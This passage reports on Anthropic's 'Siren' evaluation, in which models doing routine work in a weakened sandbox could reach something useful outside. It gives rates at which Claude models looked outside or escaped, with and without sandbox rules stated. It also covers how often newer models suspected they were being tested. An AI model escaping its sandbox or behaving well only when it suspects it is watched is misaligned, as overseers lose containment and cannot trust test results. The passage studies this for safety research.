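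In November, Anthropic published Siren, a test that adds the command missing from the original prompts. Siren gives a model routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the company's summary quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). The rate fell to about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules. However, Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the rules in place, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

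Because the researchers ran the scenarios with and without the rules, the results show that the added text changed what the models did, but not how. The four newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Clubic reports that the researchers don't know whether suspicion or training made the newer models careful. A model could treat a list of sandbox rules as a command or as a further hint that someone is watching. Moving the same rules into a document about a different sandbox would help distinguish these explanations, since the hint would remain but the rules would no longer apply to the model.
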